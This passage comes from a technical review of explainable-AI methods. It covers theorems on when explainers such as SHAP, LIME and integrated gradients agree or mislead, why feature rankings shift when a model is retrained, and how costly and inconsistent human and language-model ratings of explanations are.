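Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, reduce most of these choices to two. They show that eight common explainers all do what LIME does openly, which is to fit a simple model $g$ to the full model $f$ near the input. In their notation, an explainer returns

$$g^* = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{Z}} \; \ell(f, g, x, \xi)$$

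Here $x$ is the input and $\xi$ is a random change to it. The distribution $\mathcal{Z}$ of these changes defines the neighbourhood, which is the set of altered copies that count and how much each one counts. The loss $\ell$ measures how badly $g$ matches $f$ on a copy, and $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of allowed simple models. For all eight explainers, $\mathcal{G}$ contains only linear models, so they differ in the neighbourhood and the loss.

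The two losses are squared error, which compares the outputs of $f$ and $g$, and gradient matching, which compares their slopes. If $g$ is linear, its slopes are the same everywhere, and the average squared distance between them and the slopes of $f$ is smallest when they equal the average slopes of $f$. An explainer that fits a linear $g$ by gradient matching therefore returns the average slopes of $f$ over the neighbourhood it uses.

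This explains four of the methods. SmoothGrad is the average slope when the neighbourhood is a cloud of Gaussian noise around the input, and it becomes the plain gradient as the cloud shrinks to a point. Integrated gradients is the average slope times the input when the neighbourhood is the line of scaled-down copies between zero and the input. Shrinking that line towards the input gives gradient times input.

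The table also includes LIME, Kernel SHAP and two methods not yet discussed, C-LIME and occlusion. C-LIME is a version of LIME that adds noise to features instead of switching them off. Occlusion sets one feature at a time to zero and records how far the output falls. The last column gives each explainer's result for the toy model at $(2, 2)$.

| Explainer | Altered copies of the input | What the fit compares | Toy model |
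|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise added, shrinking to nothing | Slopes | (3, 4) |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise added | Slopes | (3, 4) |
| C-LIME | Gaussian noise added | Outputs | (3, 4) |
| Integrated gradients | Whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | Slopes | (6, 4) |
| Gradient times input | Whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes | (6, 8) |
| LIME | Random features set to 0, copies near the input weighted more | Outputs | (6, 4) |
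| Kernel SHAP | Random features set to 0, Shapley weights | Outputs | (6, 4) |
| Occlusion | One feature at a time set to 0 | Change in output | (6, 4) |

The three explainers that add noise agree with one another, and so do four of the five that scale features down or switch them off. The two groups differ partly because they use different units. On a linear model, the noise-adding explainers return the model's weights, while the other five return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. Dividing the integrated gradients scores by the feature values, both 2, turns $(6, 4)$ into average slopes of $(3, 2)$, which can be compared directly with the gradient's $(3, 4)$. The two explainers now agree about $x_1$, because the model is linear in $x_1$. They still disagree about $x_2$, whatever the units, because the model's slope in $x_2$ averages 2 between 0 and 2 but is 4 at the input.

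To check the mathematics, Han and colleagues trained networks on two tabular datasets, one on national life expectancy and one on home equity loans. They explained 100 predictions twice, once with standard software and once by fitting linear models as the theory prescribes. The two versions of each method gave very similar scores. SmoothGrad and the plain gradient formed one cluster, while LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input formed another. Krishna and colleagues had found much the same split on COMPAS. The neighbourhood account therefore explains which methods agree, as well as why they can differ.

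### The no-free-lunch theorem

A straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, so a linear explanation that fits well in one place has to fit badly in another. Han and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Write $\ell(f, g, x)$ for the mismatch between the full model and a simple one at a single point $x$. The distance from $f$ to the whole class of simple models is the smallest worst-case mismatch that any of them can achieve:

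$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \max_{x} \; \ell(f, g, x)$$

If an explanation $g^*$ has a mismatch of at most some small $\epsilon$ throughout one neighbourhood of the input, then by the theorem the same input has another neighbourhood in which the mismatch of $g^*$ reaches at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$.

To prove this, let $x_{\text{adv}}$ be the point, among all possible inputs, where $g^*$ is most wrong. The mismatch there must be at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$, since no simple model has a smaller worst-case mismatch than that. The second neighbourhood is the set of points on the straight line from the original input to $x_{\text{adv}}$.

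The $x_1$ term in the toy model is already linear, so the task is to approximate the curve $x_2^2$ with a line, assuming $x_2$ is between 0 and 2.

- The gradient corresponds to the line $4x_2 - 4$, which touches the curve at the input, $x_2 = 2$. At $x_2 = 0$ it is wrong by 4.
- Integrated gradients from zero corresponds to the line $2x_2$. It is exact at the baseline and at the input, and wrong by 1 halfway between them.
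- The line with the smallest worst error is $2x_2 - 0.5$, which is wrong by 0.5 at 0, 1 and 2. Measured as an absolute error, $d(f, \mathcal{G})$ is therefore 0.5.

The integrated gradients line has the smaller maximum error, but it is inaccurate for small changes. Raising $x_2$ from 2 to 2.1 has a true effect of 0.41, which the integrated gradients line estimates as 0.2 and the gradient estimates as 0.4.

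How badly an explanation must fail depends on the distance $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. For a linear model the distance is zero, so the theorem doesn't imply any failure. For a strongly curved model the distance is large, but the theorem guarantees only that a bad neighbourhood exists, and that neighbourhood may reach far from the input, into a region nobody asked about. In practice, "the best explanation" has no meaning until somebody chooses a neighbourhood, which means deciding what the user wants to know.

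A related experiment by Han and colleagues suggests that testing may not settle the disagreement, because explainers did best when the test used the same kind of altered input that they do. The researchers altered the features that each explainer had ranked as least important and measured how much the network's output changed, with smaller changes counting as better. When they set those features to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best. When they added noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient did best.

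### What a SHAP or integrated gradients score can reveal

The no-free-lunch theorem allows an explanation to be reliable close to the input, where most users want it to be. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that a large family of explanation methods can be unreliable even there.

Their theorem covers every explainer that is complete and linear. An explainer is complete if its scores sum to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which their designers present as advantages.

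The user in the theorem sees only the scores and has to decide between two descriptions of how the model behaves near the input. For example, the output might rise or fall as an applicant's income goes up a little. Call one description the null hypothesis. Specificity is the probability that the user accepts it when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the alternative is true. Both are worst cases over all the models that fit the description. The theorem states that, whatever rule the user follows,

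$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

No way of reading the scores can guarantee a better trade-off between the two measures than guessing. A user who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would get 0.5 on both measures, which reaches this limit. Always giving the same answer also reaches it, with 1 on one measure and 0 on the other.

Two conditions must hold. The baseline must put some weight outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, as an all-zero or all-black input normally does. The class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. ReLU units are a standard network component whose output is zero up to a threshold and rises in a straight line after it. Networks built from them satisfy the second condition once they are moderately large.

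A model with one feature is enough to show why the theorem holds. By completeness, the feature's score equals the model's output at the input minus its output at the baseline. Suppose the input is 2, the baseline is 0, and the user wants to know whether the output rises or falls between 1.5 and 2.5.

- Model A is $f(x) = x$. It rises throughout, and its score is $2 - 0 = 2$.
- Model B climbs from 0 at $x = 0$ to 2.5 at $x = 1.5$, then falls along $4 - x$. Its output at 2 is also 2, so its score is also 2.

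The score is identical, but the right answer is "rises" for A and "falls" for B. The same construction works for any score, because a model's output can change by any amount between the baseline and the neighbourhood. For example, a third model could match A between 1.5 and 2.5 but output 5 at zero, which would make its score $-3$. Linearity extends the argument to many features, since a model can depend only on the feature being scored.

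A positive score therefore doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a score of zero doesn't imply that the feature makes no difference. But Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which Liu and colleagues took Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of patients' survival.

The theorem is about worst cases, so training could in principle produce only models for which the scores are a good guide. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore looked beyond examples that might seem contrived, like Model B, in two ways. First, they proved that for a simple family of one-variable polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, the sign of a complete and linear score is the wrong guide to the slope at least a quarter of the time. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, moved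 each feature up or down by as much as 10% of its range, and tested whether the scores could be used to identify which direction raised the output and which features the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment.

The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular datasets. On the image datasets, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was near chance. Integrated gradients generally did worse with a baseline that set each feature to its average than with one that set each feature to its minimum. Bilodeau and colleagues see no way to know the right baseline in advance without knowing a lot about the data and the model.

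The theorem shows that an explanation may correctly divide the difference from a baseline among the features, yet be useless for predicting what would happen if a feature changed. It is therefore unsurprising when a SHAP score and a gradient have opposite signs, because they measure different things. The theorem does not show that explainers must disagree. Later papers have misstated it as a proof that no explainer can be both complete and linear, but SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

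There are also several ways around the theorem's limits. If the model is linear, nearly all the methods recover its behaviour. If the change to the input is small enough, the gradient gives the right answer. A user with access to the model can also run it on altered inputs instead of relying on the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test whether a model responds to a group of ten pixels, such as a watermark on an X-ray, with no false alarms and over 90% of real effects detected. This estimate assumes a known limit on how fast the output can change, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features.

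### When an explanation carries any information

The gradient describes the effect of small enough changes, but how small depends on the model. Subtracting the ripple $0.001 \sin(10{,}000(x_1 - 2))$ from the toy model changes its output by at most 0.001. But the ripple is so steep that the slope for $x_1$ at the input drops from 3 to $-7$, making the gradient $(-7, 4)$. This gradient is correct, but it is useless for predicting the effect of changing $x_1$ by more than about a thousandth.

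Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, use modifications like this one to ask what a reader can learn with certainty from an explanation. The reader starts with a class of functions that the model might be, such as all decision trees. The prediction rules out every function that gives a different output for this input, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if, for some possible random sample of other inputs, it also rules out some pattern of predictions on that sample. This definition is easy to satisfy, since excluding a few patterns in a tiny region is enough.

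Common explainers fail to clear it when the class contains arbitrarily complicated functions:

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, even with a limit on how steep they are | Functions with a limit on both the slope and how fast it changes |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| Anchor (a rule that usually fixes the prediction) | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth, or any tree if the rule has no exceptions |
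| Counterfactual | Trees of any depth, and continuous functions | Trees of limited depth, or all of these if it is provably the nearest one |

The proofs for the gradient and SHAP have the same structure. Given an explanation and any finite set of other inputs, Günther and colleagues build a function that has that explanation and makes any chosen predictions on the other inputs. For the gradient, they change the function only in a tiny region around the input, as the ripple does. SHAP uses much more of the input space, but its scores still depend only on the average output and the outputs at points that share at least one feature value with the input. A deep tree can produce any required outputs at those points while fitting the other inputs in leaves too small to contain any of the points. The same construction works for any finite number of explanations, so collecting more of them doesn't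 determine the predictions on other inputs either.

The result for counterfactuals assumes that a counterfactual is guaranteed to be the nearest input with a different decision. Every closer input must then keep the original decision, which gives the reader information about a whole region. Practical software uses search heuristics that return a nearby input without proving it is the nearest, so the reader can be sure only of the decision at that one point.

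These results concern what a reader can conclude with certainty. A reader who has good reason to think that trained networks rarely contain steep ripples can learn a lot from a gradient, but part of that conclusion comes from what the reader already knows about networks. Günther and colleagues recommend making such knowledge explicit by publishing some fact about how simple or stable the model is along with the explanation. They have proved their results only for tabular data. They also treat informativeness as a minimum requirement, so an explanation that meets it may still be useless.

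### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

An impossibility theorem published in May 2026 concerns a different kind of conflict, between explanations of different models. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider a developer who trains a model, ranks its features by overall importance, retrains it with a different random seed, and gets a different ranking. They prove, with a computer check in the proof language Lean, that no ranking can have all three of the following properties when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated with each other:

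- It is faithful, so that a feature with a higher importance score in a model ranks higher.
- It is stable, so that the same ranking applies to every retrained model.
- It is complete, so that it puts every pair of features in order, with no ties. This has nothing to do with completeness in the sense of scores that sum to a total.

Suppose a model is trained to predict $x_1 + x_2$, where each feature has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.98. One training run produces $1.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and another produces $0.5x_1 + 1.5x_2$. Because the features are nearly identical, how a model splits the weight between them has little effect on its predictions. Each model's average squared error is 0.01, about 0.25% of the target's variance.

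The first model relies more on $x_1$ and the second more on $x_2$. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say $x_1$. To be stable, the ranking must keep $x_1$ first for the second model, but to be faithful to that model it must put $x_2$ first, so it can't be both. The same conflict arises if the ranking starts with $x_2$, and the argument requires only two acceptable models that order the features differently.

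Caraker and colleagues give the example of a lender that has to tell rejected applicants the main reason for the decision. Income and debt-to-income ratio are often strongly correlated, so the stated reason could change with the random seed. They also trained 50 boosted-tree models on a breast cancer dataset. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in 48% of comparisons between models, close to the 50% expected by chance. Part of this instability arose because each model had its own split of the data into training and test examples. When all the models used the same split, the number of feature pairs that swapped in more than 10% of comparisons fell from 162 to 102 out of 435.

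Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. Another pair of features in the same data had a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, and they swapped order only 2% of the time. The theorem applies to pairs for which retraining produces both orders.

The theorem does not apply to a single trained model, which has only one order of feature importance, so it can't explain why SHAP and integrated gradients disagree about one patient. It does matter when someone retrains a model to check an explanation, because a new ranking may correctly describe the new model. One way to avoid the problem is to allow ties in the ranking, which can be found by averaging importance over many models.

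### Which conflicts more computation would remove

Two explainers can disagree about one prediction of one model because they measure different things, because their estimates are noisy, or because at least one is wrong. Of these causes, more computation reliably removes only the noise.

Caraker and colleagues measured sampling noise in Kernel SHAP by explaining one fixed network 20 times, each time with a new random set of 50 background examples to stand in for missing features. The order of 47 of the 435 feature pairs was unstable. With 200 background examples, only 18 were. Across 20 retrained networks, 380 pairs were unstable, so sampling accounted for only a small part of that instability. Han and colleagues point out that LIME's linear model can also overfit when there are only a few altered copies, because the usual implementations don't hold any back to check the fit. More copies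 would fix this, just as more steps along the path would make integrated gradients more exact.

Some settings, such as LIME's $\sigma$, change what an explanation method measures. $\sigma$ controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. For $x_1 x_2^2$ at $(2, 2)$, LIME has only four possible copies, and the output is 8 when both features are on and 0 otherwise. If all four copies count equally, the best linear fit with a constant term gives $(4, 4)$, the same as the Shapley calculation. If $\sigma$ is so small that the copy with both features off hardly counts, the fit approaches $(8, 8)$, the same as occlusion. Both fits already include every possible copy, so extra sampling can't bring the answers together. The baseline, SHAP's choice of background population and the amount of noise in SmoothGrad also change what is measured, so more computation makes the answer for each setting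 more stable but doesn't make the answers agree.

In Krishna and colleagues' experiment, explanation methods disagreed even with ample samples, which suggests that differences of this kind matter more than noise. Bilodeau and colleagues and Günther and colleagues also assume perfectly computed scores in their proofs, so their results would still apply with better estimates.

Plain error means that a score doesn't answer any reasonable question about the model. Han and colleagues could not fit guided backpropagation into their account because theoretical work has shown that its maps are largely independent of the model. This agrees with the weight-randomisation test, in which its maps hardly changed. They exclude DeepLIFT because two networks that compute exactly the same function can get different DeepLIFT scores if their internal wiring differs, so the scores can't describe the function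 alone. Running either method for longer would not correct its fault.

Researchers can often tell the sources of disagreement apart. Running each explainer several times shows how much of a conflict is noise. Giving both explainers the same baseline removes one difference in what they measure, and testing them on a linear model with known weights can expose an error. In the diabetes case, if the network's estimate always rises with body mass index, integrated gradients and an exact Shapley calculation must give body mass index the same sign when both compare the patient with the same single reference patient. If the signs differ, either the estimate doesn't always rise with body mass index or one of the calculations is wrong.

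## Why human judgements of explanations are costly and inconsistent

When two explainers address different questions about a model, more tests on the model won't show which explanation is more useful. The people who read the explanations might be able to judge, but researchers rarely ask them, and when they do, the answers vary a lot from person to person.

### How many papers test explanations on people

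For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched titles and abstracts in Scopus, a large database of research papers, and found 18,254 papers that mention explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 of them also had a phrase like "user feedback" or "human evaluation" in the title or abstract. The researchers read these 253, excluded 16 as off topic, and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, reported a study with people.

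Nauta and colleagues got a much higher figure. In their review, 22% of the 312 papers that introduced an explanation method included a user study. Later papers quote this share as either one in seven or one in five, which is closer.

The two figures differ so much mainly because they have different denominators. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduce a method, from twelve leading conferences, and read the main text of each one. Suh and colleagues divided by all 18,254 papers that their search returned. If a hospital team runs SHAP on its own data and mentions explainable AI in the abstract, that total includes its paper, even though the team may claim nothing new about explanations. The search also missed any user study that the title and abstract didn't mention.

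The true share across the whole literature is therefore probably higher than 0.7%, though Suh and colleagues point out that even a tenfold undercount would leave it at only 7%. For new methods at leading conferences, 22% is the better estimate. That share stayed around 20% from 2016 to 2020, while the share of papers with quantitative evaluation rose slightly.

Studies with the intended users are even rarer. Domain experts took part in only 23% of the user studies that Nauta and colleagues found, or about 16 of the 312 papers. Suh and colleagues found several papers with two or three experts, and many that recruited college students when the intended users were pilots, doctors or cybersecurity staff. Thirteen of the 128 papers didn't report how many people took part.

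Another 109 papers used the terms of human testing without testing their method on anyone. Some argued that a model explainable by design needs no experiment. Others compared their explanations with labels people had already written, which shows whether the two match but not whether anyone understands the explanations.

### What a study costs

Pay for online workers may be the smallest part of the cost of collecting human judgements. In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) recruited 75 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The workers rated 15 systems that answer questions from Wikipedia articles and list the sentences that support each answer. Five workers rated each system on 25 questions, taking about 66 seconds per question on average, so the experiment needed roughly 34 hours of rating. At an assumed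 wage of \$15 an hour, that would cost a little over \$500 before fees.

A study's results apply only to the systems and group of people it tested, which raises the cost of human evaluation. Schuff and colleagues warn that findings from high-school students might not carry over to language researchers. Each new explainer, model or user group needs new ratings, so the total number of ratings multiplies.

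In *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations*, Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues (2024) used 20 explainers to explain several models' predictions on 1,000 photographs from four datasets. This produced 46 explanations for each photograph, of which people rated about 21. Five people answered six questions about each rated explanation, for a reported total of 633,000 answers. Rating all 46 explanations for each photograph would have taken 1.38 million answers.

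The project needed 24 raters in India, a contractor to build the rating website, a psychologist to help design the procedure, a training course and weekly meetings. Its size is uncertain, because the paper also reports that each rater had 147 explanations to judge, and 24 people answering six questions about each would give only about 21,000 answers. Even so, the project compared an unusually large number of explainers. Kazmierczak and colleagues list eight earlier human studies, with between 46 and 241 participants, and none compared more than six explainers.

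No study that relies on human ratings could cover all the settings of an explainer. Each new baseline for integrated gradients, for example, produces another explanation to rate. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that small changes to parameters can easily produce thousands of explanations, far more than people can rate.

Experts are harder to find than online workers, whatever the budget. Kazmierczak and colleagues say user studies are often unfeasible when the raters need special training, as in medicine. Ethics review also takes time. In *iLLuMinaTE*, Swamy, Romano and colleagues (2024) built a system that explains to students why a model expects them to pass or fail an online course, and a university board had to approve the collection and analysis of student data. Hiring online workers raises a separate ethical problem, since critics cited by Nauta and colleagues argue that the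 platforms are largely unregulated and pay badly.

### How kappa measures agreement

Once researchers have their ratings, they need to know how far the raters agree. The percentage of matching answers can be misleading, because two people who both say "helpful" most of the time will often match by chance. Kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching answers, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each rater kept the same mix of answers but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

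Suppose two people each label 100 explanations "helpful" or "unhelpful" and give the same label to 70 of them. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Each rater says "helpful" 50 times | Each rater says "helpful" 80 times |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "helpful" | 35 | 65 |
| Both say "unhelpful" | 35 | 5 |
| They disagree | 30 | 30 |
| Observed agreement $p_o$ | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Chance agreement $p_e$ | 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 | 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 |
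| Kappa | 0.40 | 0.06 |

The raters agree on 70% of the explanations in both columns. But in the right-hand column, random answers would have agreed almost as often, so the 70% is little evidence that the raters share a standard.

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. Weighted kappa is for ordered scales and counts a 5 and a 6 as a smaller disagreement than a 1 and a 7.

### How far people agree about explanations

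In *SALKG*, Chan, Xu and colleagues (2021) studied models that answer common-sense questions using a knowledge graph, a network of linked facts. One question asks what kind of store a merchant has if they sell produce. The explanations mark whether the graph helped the model and which paths through it mattered most. Ten people rated each path from 0 to 2 for how useful it was in reaching the model's answer.

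Schuff and colleagues asked their workers to rate, on seven-point scales, whether each explanation helped them decide if the answer was correct and whether it helped them understand how the system had reached that answer. They also asked the workers whether the answer was correct.

| Study | What people judged | Statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Usefulness of a graph, from three of its paths | Fleiss' kappa | 0.21 |
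| Chan and colleagues | Usefulness of a single path | Fleiss' kappa | 0.13 |
| Schuff and colleagues | Helps to decide if the answer is correct | Weighted kappa | 0.30 |
| Schuff and colleagues | Helps to understand how the system got the answer | Weighted kappa | 0.33 |
| Schuff and colleagues | The answer is correct | Weighted kappa | 0.42 |

All five figures are low. The 0.42 measures agreement on a question with a right answer, rather than on explanations. It is a useful comparison because workers reached only moderate agreement even on that question. Some of them were probably guessing, since the instructions asked them to rely on the system's explanation instead of searching the internet.

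In the SalKG study, raters gave nearly the same average score to graphs the explainer had marked as useful (0.929) and graphs it had marked as not useful (0.935). Chan and colleagues conclude that matching human judgement may not be the best measure of an explanation's quality. The result for graphs is weak evidence, though, because a graph can contain hundreds of paths and raters saw only three chosen at random, which may not have been the ones that mattered. But this sampling can't explain why raters disagreed with one another, since they all judged the same paths.

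Low agreement also makes a study more expensive, because researchers have to average over more people. If kappa is roughly the correlation between two raters, a standard formula from psychological testing gives the reliability of an average over $n$ raters:

$$R = \frac{n\kappa}{1 + (n-1)\kappa}$$

$R$ is the expected correlation between the average score from $n$ people and the average from another $n$ people of the same kind. To reach an $R$ of 0.8, a study needs two raters per explanation if kappa is 0.71, ten if it is 0.30, and 27 if it is 0.13. With ten raters and a kappa of 0.13, the average scores for paths in the SalKG study would have an $R$ of about 0.60, making them more reliable than any one person's score but still noisy.

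Averaging raters' scores cancels only the differences between individuals. If every rater has the same bias, the average has it too, and adding raters makes the biased answer look more certain.

### Why ratings differ

People sometimes disagree about an explanation because they need it for different purposes. Schuff and colleagues give the example of a heat map that colours each word of a text by its importance. A developer looking for faults in the model may find it adequate, while a customer who has never seen a heat map may struggle to understand it. Schuff and colleagues also cite experiments by Vasilyeva and colleagues (2015), in which people's goals affected how good they thought an explanation was. Wang and Yin (2021) found that an explanation's effect also depends strongly on how much the reader knows about the subject.

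Vague questions make this worse. Suh and colleagues report that many of the studies they read asked little more than a yes-or-no question about whether a method was explainable. Others asked people to choose between the new method and an obviously worse alternative, such as a text with grammatical errors.

The experiment by Schuff and colleagues shows how much ratings can depend on the wording of the question. One of the five artificial systems among the 15 they tested gave a random answer to each question but listed the correct supporting sentences. Workers rated its explanations at 5.4 out of 7 for helping them decide whether the answer was correct, and at 2.1 for helping them understand how the system had reached it. Both ratings make sense, because workers could use the sentences to spot wrong answers, but the system hadn't used them to choose its answers. If the survey had asked only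 "Is this a good explanation?", each worker would have had to decide which kind of help to rate, and two workers who agreed about both could have given opposite scores.

People also bring their own rules for answering. One worker said they treated every answer as incorrect until the system proved it correct. Someone who assumed answers were correct until shown otherwise would score the same uninformative explanations differently. The interface can also affect people's answers. When Sullivan and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark the relevant words in a text, the choices changed greatly depending on whether people could mark several words at once.

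Other distortions may affect most raters in the same direction. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable rather than whether the reasoning supports it. Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) found that it affects which explainer people prefer. Schuff and colleagues (2022) found that people misread heat maps over text because of irrelevant features such as word length, so they come away with the wrong scores even if the explainer scored the words correctly.

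Ratings of image explanations have similar problems. For one question in the study by Kazmierczak and colleagues, raters saw a heavily altered photograph for which the model had changed its prediction, and judged how much the explanation had changed. A large change was desirable. Heat maps did worse on this question than explanations that list concepts such as "wheel" or "beak", although raters preferred heat maps on the other five questions. The researchers suggest that laying a heat map over the photograph makes changes harder to notice. If so, the scores partly measure how the explanation was displayed rather than what the explainer computed.

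They also asked raters whether "the explanation provided for the model prediction can be trusted". The raters saw a photograph, a prediction and a heat map, from which they could judge only whether the explanation was plausible. Their answers had a correlation of at most 0.11 with computed tests of faithfulness.

### When people prefer the less useful system

Even careful, consistent raters might be wrong about what helps them. Buçinca and colleagues (2020) had people make decisions with two AI support systems. Schuff and colleagues report that participants trusted one system more and rated it as more helpful, but made significantly better decisions with the other. Their ratings also did not predict how well they would do.

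This is a serious problem for using preferences to choose between explainers. In that experiment, the participants would have voted for the system they made worse decisions with, and a larger group would probably have done the same. A 2021 follow-up study by Buçinca and colleagues found a trade-off between how much people liked an explainable system and how well they worked with it.

One possible reason is that easy material makes people overconfident. Schuff and colleagues cite an experiment by Scharrer and colleagues (2012) in which lay people read either easy or difficult scientific arguments. The easy arguments convinced them more and led them to underestimate the limits of their own knowledge. A short, clear explanation of a model could have the same effect, although the experiment wasn't about AI.

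Measuring decisions instead of opinions avoids this problem, but only if the task is realistic. Buçinca and colleagues also found that results from simplified tasks can contradict results from real decisions. The cheaper human-grounded studies in Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme use simplified tasks, so researchers who rely on them may choose the wrong explainer, even when the studies measure performance.

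Preferences still matter because people won't use an explanation they dislike, however much it would help them, as Schuff and colleagues point out. They recommend collecting both kinds of evidence, along with written comments, and reporting the results separately instead of averaging them into a single score.

### Whether better studies give more consistent ratings

Human judges can reach reasonable agreement. Swamy and colleagues used a language model to turn the output of explainers such as LIME into short reports for students. Three experts checked the same 42 reports and reached an average kappa of 0.71. They answered up to eight yes-or-no questions about each report rather than giving it an overall score. The questions included whether the report used the model's prediction correctly and whether it relied only on the explainer's results.

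Experts can answer most of these questions by looking at the data, which is probably why agreement was so high. The questions test whether the report followed its instructions. A report could pass every check and still be useless to a student, so the researchers had 114 students compare the reports with standard explanations in a separate study. The students preferred the new reports 89.5% of the time, but Buçinca and colleagues' result is a reason not to treat that preference as proof that the reports would help them more.

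Kazmierczak and colleagues report even higher agreement, with weighted kappas between 0.73 and 0.85 for their six questions. Training and weekly meetings may have helped. The figures aren't comparable with the others, however. Each measures how well a randomly chosen rater agrees with the most common score among the five people who rated the same explanation, including that rater, rather than how well two raters agree with each other.

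To see how much this can inflate the result, suppose five people toss coins to decide whether an explanation is good. Each person will agree with the majority if at least two of the other four tosses match theirs, which happens 11 times out of 16, or 69% of the time. Chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 0.38 even though nobody has looked at the explanation. The real raters did much better than that, but their agreement with one another must be lower than 0.73 to 0.85 suggests.

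Schuff and colleagues defend varied ratings on different grounds. They argue that an explanation's quality depends on its audience, but that similar people will react to it in similar ways. Researchers can therefore measure quality objectively within a suitable group, such as native Spanish speakers reading a Spanish text. They also argue that disagreement is a sign of error when people are labelling data, but may be the finding itself when researchers want to know what users think. If half of a hospital's patients understand an explanation and half don't, a low agreement score (kappa) is accurate.

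This is a good reason not to discard ratings just because kappa is low, but a low kappa can come from either real differences of opinion or carelessness. Having the same people rate the same explanations twice would help separate the two, since someone with a settled opinion should give similar answers both times.

The design of the Schuff experiment also makes the distinction difficult. Each worker saw only one system, and only five workers rated each system, so a system that happened to get two harsh raters would score badly even if its explanations were good. Having every worker rate several systems would reduce this problem, but sessions would be longer, and seeing one system might affect how workers rate the next.

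The argument about audiences also does not help much in choosing between SHAP and integrated gradients for a single patient. A well-defined group of doctors could agree on which explanation is clearer without knowing which one is faithful to the model.

### Language models as substitute raters

Language models can rate thousands of explanations quickly and without fatigue, so researchers have started using them in place of people. Swamy and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the same 42 reports and yes-or-no questions as their experts, and its answers matched the humans' 94.7% of the time. Because of this agreement, they used GPT-4o to check all 21,915 reports, whereas human experts had checked 315.

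The 94.7% agreement is not corrected for chance. If humans and model had both answered "yes" half the time, kappa would be 0.89. If both had answered "yes" 90% of the time, kappa would be 0.70, about the same as between the human experts. In either case the model looks like an adequate replacement for this task, but the task was to check a text against a list of specific requirements.

A more recent example has the same limitation. In *OpenVAM*, Hooshanfar, Kazerouni and colleagues (2026) trained a system that predicts where people will look in an image and explains why in words. They used GPT-4.1 to grade the explanations, and report that its grades correlate well with human ratings and give stable rankings when the grading is repeated. But GPT-4.1 had a reference explanation for each one. Explanations of a real model's prediction have no such reference, so this result doesn't show that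 a language model could grade them.

Predicting people's opinions without a reference is much harder. Kazmierczak and colleagues used their ratings to train a program that predicts how people would score a new explanation. It converts the explanation into numbers with a vision-language model, which handles both images and text. When predicting whether an explanation matched the rater's own, the program reached a weighted kappa of at most 0.47 with the most common human score, compared with 0.85 for the human raters. On the four questions about clarity and stability, its best kappas were between 0.18 and 0.24. Part of the gap is artificial, because the most common score includes each human rater's own answer but not the program's.

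The researchers also compared the program's scores with an earlier benchmark that imitates human judgements of three explainers, and they describe the rankings as consistent. Both rankings put guided backpropagation last by a wide margin, but they order RISE and Grad-CAM differently. The program's scores for those two were almost tied, at 3.11 and 3.15.

A system that imitates human raters well would also copy their mistakes. When Kazmierczak and colleagues adjusted RISE to maximise only the predicted human score, it began to highlight spurious regions of the image and omit others. They warn that an explainer built this way would ignore what the model does.

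### Language models as substitute users

In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) used language models both to rate explanations and to stand in for the people reading them. They trained three models to play the survival game Crafter with different habits. One collected diamonds, for example, and another avoided attacking monsters. Several systems then explained the models' decisions in words.

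As a rater, the language model scored each explanation from 0 to 1 for how informative, relevant and fluent it was. As a user, it read the explanation and wrote five predictions about what the game-playing model would do if the situation changed, such as having no iron. A program then made each change and ran the game-playing model to check the prediction. The share of correct predictions was the explanation's faithfulness score.

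| System that wrote the explanations | Informative | Relevant | Fluent | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display of raw explainer output | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| Language model, no checking | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| Language model that tests its claims on the game-playing model | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.46 |

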